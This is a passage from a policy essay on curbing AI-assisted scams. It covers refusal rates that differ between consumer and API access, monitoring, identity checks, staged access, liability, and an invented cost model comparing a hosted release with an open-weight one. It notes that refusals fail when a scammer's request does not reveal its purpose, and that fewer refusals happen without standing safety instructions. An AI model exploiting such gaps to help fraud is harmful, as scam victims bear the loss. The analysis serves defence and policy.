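Refusal training works when the request reveals the purpose. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked for a scene in a novel in which a character makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but declined to write out the call, explaining that the script would be just as usable outside the story. A model could decline to write a bank impersonator's script for the same reason.

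Judging by Anthropic's figures, refusals also depend on how the customer gets access. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.5% of harmful requests on the company's consumer website, where it has standing safety instructions. The rate was 94.7% without those instructions through the API, which lets software use the model directly. The model therefore failed about 11 times as often through the API, which a gang would want to use to automate its conversations. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for fraud, and both tests left out the filters and monitoring that real customers face.

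Honest users were little affected, since Fable 5.1 refused at most 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in either setting. Stricter training might raise that rate without stopping scammers whose requests don't mention a scam.

**Monitoring and bans** use information that a single request doesn't contain, such as the fact that one account is writing as forty different people. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which the company said it had blocked spyware vendors, propaganda groups and possible weapons research. Anthropic called these its most notable cases, not typical misuse. They show that monitoring finds some offenders, but not what share it misses.

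Messaging platforms can see more of a scam than a model's developer can. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that one operation with police disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and contributed to 21 arrests in Thailand. The arrests may have a more lasting effect, because a gang can open new accounts.

**Identity checks for heavy users** make a ban more expensive for scammers, but they help little unless the developer detects the scams quickly. Suppose a scam conversation costs a gang $0.20, and each new account requires $500 of false company documents. If the developer bans the account after 1,000 conversations, the documents add $0.50 to the cost of each one, raising it to $0.70. If the ban comes after 100,000 conversations, they add half a cent.

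There is some evidence that a large company can introduce such checks, but less evidence of what they achieve. The Record reports that verified advertisers account for 70% of Meta's advertising revenue, and that Meta wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. Checks on heavy users of a model would not affect most people, since few individuals need thousands of conversations a day. They would mostly inconvenience small businesses with customer-service bots.

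**Staged access** gives a model to a limited group first. Anthropic's vetting for Mythos suits biology and hacking, where relatively few people need the most dangerous abilities. It suits fraud less well, because fraud relies on ordinary abilities that everyone needs, such as writing letters. A developer could instead stage only the features that matter most for fraud, such as agents that start conversations with strangers, and release the rest of the model normally.

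**Warnings to banks and email providers** help most when they identify something a defender can block, such as a bank account, phone number or web domain that appears in a scammer's chats. In March 2026, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a voluntary accord against online scams. Meta names no bank among the signatories, which is a serious gap if the aim is to stop payments. After Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, phishing linked to it collapsed, which suggests that attacking shared infrastructure can work better than making messages harder to write.

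**Liability** would move the cost of fraud from victims to companies that could prevent it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. A newer government strategy would also put more responsibility on technology and telecoms companies, but critics told The Record that it lacked substantial obligations. In the US, an executive order emphasises law enforcement and compensation for victims but places no direct new duties on platforms.

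Model developers would be harder to hold liable than banks and platforms, whose systems carried the payment or the conversation. A victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages, let alone which one. The best proof would be the developer's own records, so liability would fall mostly on companies that keep good records rather than on those that release weights and can't see how they are used. A duty to monitor and respond to reports would avoid this problem, because a court could enforce it without tracing each loss to a model.

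### One set of test results, two releases

Suppose two companies have built equally capable models. One will host its model and the other will publish the weights. All the numbers here are invented, but both companies have the same results:

- Generic emails from the new model get no more clicks than those from older models.
- Without safeguards, it can hold a week-long conversation as well as a trained scam worker, at a tenth of the cost of any existing model.
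- From this, the testers estimate that gangs with unrestricted use of the model would find 1,200 victims a month instead of 1,000.

The first result gives neither company a reason to wait. The second does, because it removes a cost that limits how many people a gang can pursue. The added harm then depends on how much of this use the safeguards stop, and for how long criminals have no equivalent:

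**extra victims = 200 a month × share of criminal use that gets through × months until an equivalent is available**

We assume that 30% gets through on the hosted model in the first three months and 10% after that, as the company learns what scam accounts look like. On the open-weight model, we assume that everything gets through. An "equivalent" is another model that is as good and as cheap and has no effective safeguards.

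| Months until an equivalent is available | Extra victims, hosted | Extra victims, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 600 |
| 12 | 360 | 2,400 |
| 36 | 840 | 7,200 |

If an equivalent model already exists, both companies should release, because holding back would deprive honest users of a useful model and protect nobody. The marginal-risk argument is right in this case. A developer can check whether an equivalent exists by running the same tests on the best open-weight models available.

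If the likely gap is a year, the company should still release the hosted model, but without some features at first. It should limit agents that contact strangers to verified customers, look for accounts running many similar relationships, and share what it finds with messaging platforms and banks. At an average loss of $5,000, the remaining harm would be about $1.8 million, which the benefits of a useful general-purpose model could easily outweigh.

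The open-weight release would cost victims about $12 million over the same year. It could also have benefits that the hosted model lacks, such as letting a bank screen customers' messages without sending them to another company. To break even on fraud alone, such uses would have to protect 170 more people a month than the hosted model does. That is possible, but the developer should have some evidence, such as results from a trial with a few banks, before counting on it.

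The two decisions differ more in what happens if the estimate is wrong than in their average outcomes. If the true effect were 1,000 extra victims a month, the host might notice after three months and shut the feature down, after 3,000 people had been harmed. The other company could do nothing, and 12,000 people would be harmed by the end of the year.

So the second company should host its model first and withhold the weights. It should set a date to review that decision, perhaps in six months, and say in advance what would lead it to release the weights: an equivalent model from someone else, less fraud in real use than predicted from the tests, or banks and platforms that have learned to catch these conversations. Otherwise, a temporary delay could become permanent without anyone having to defend it.
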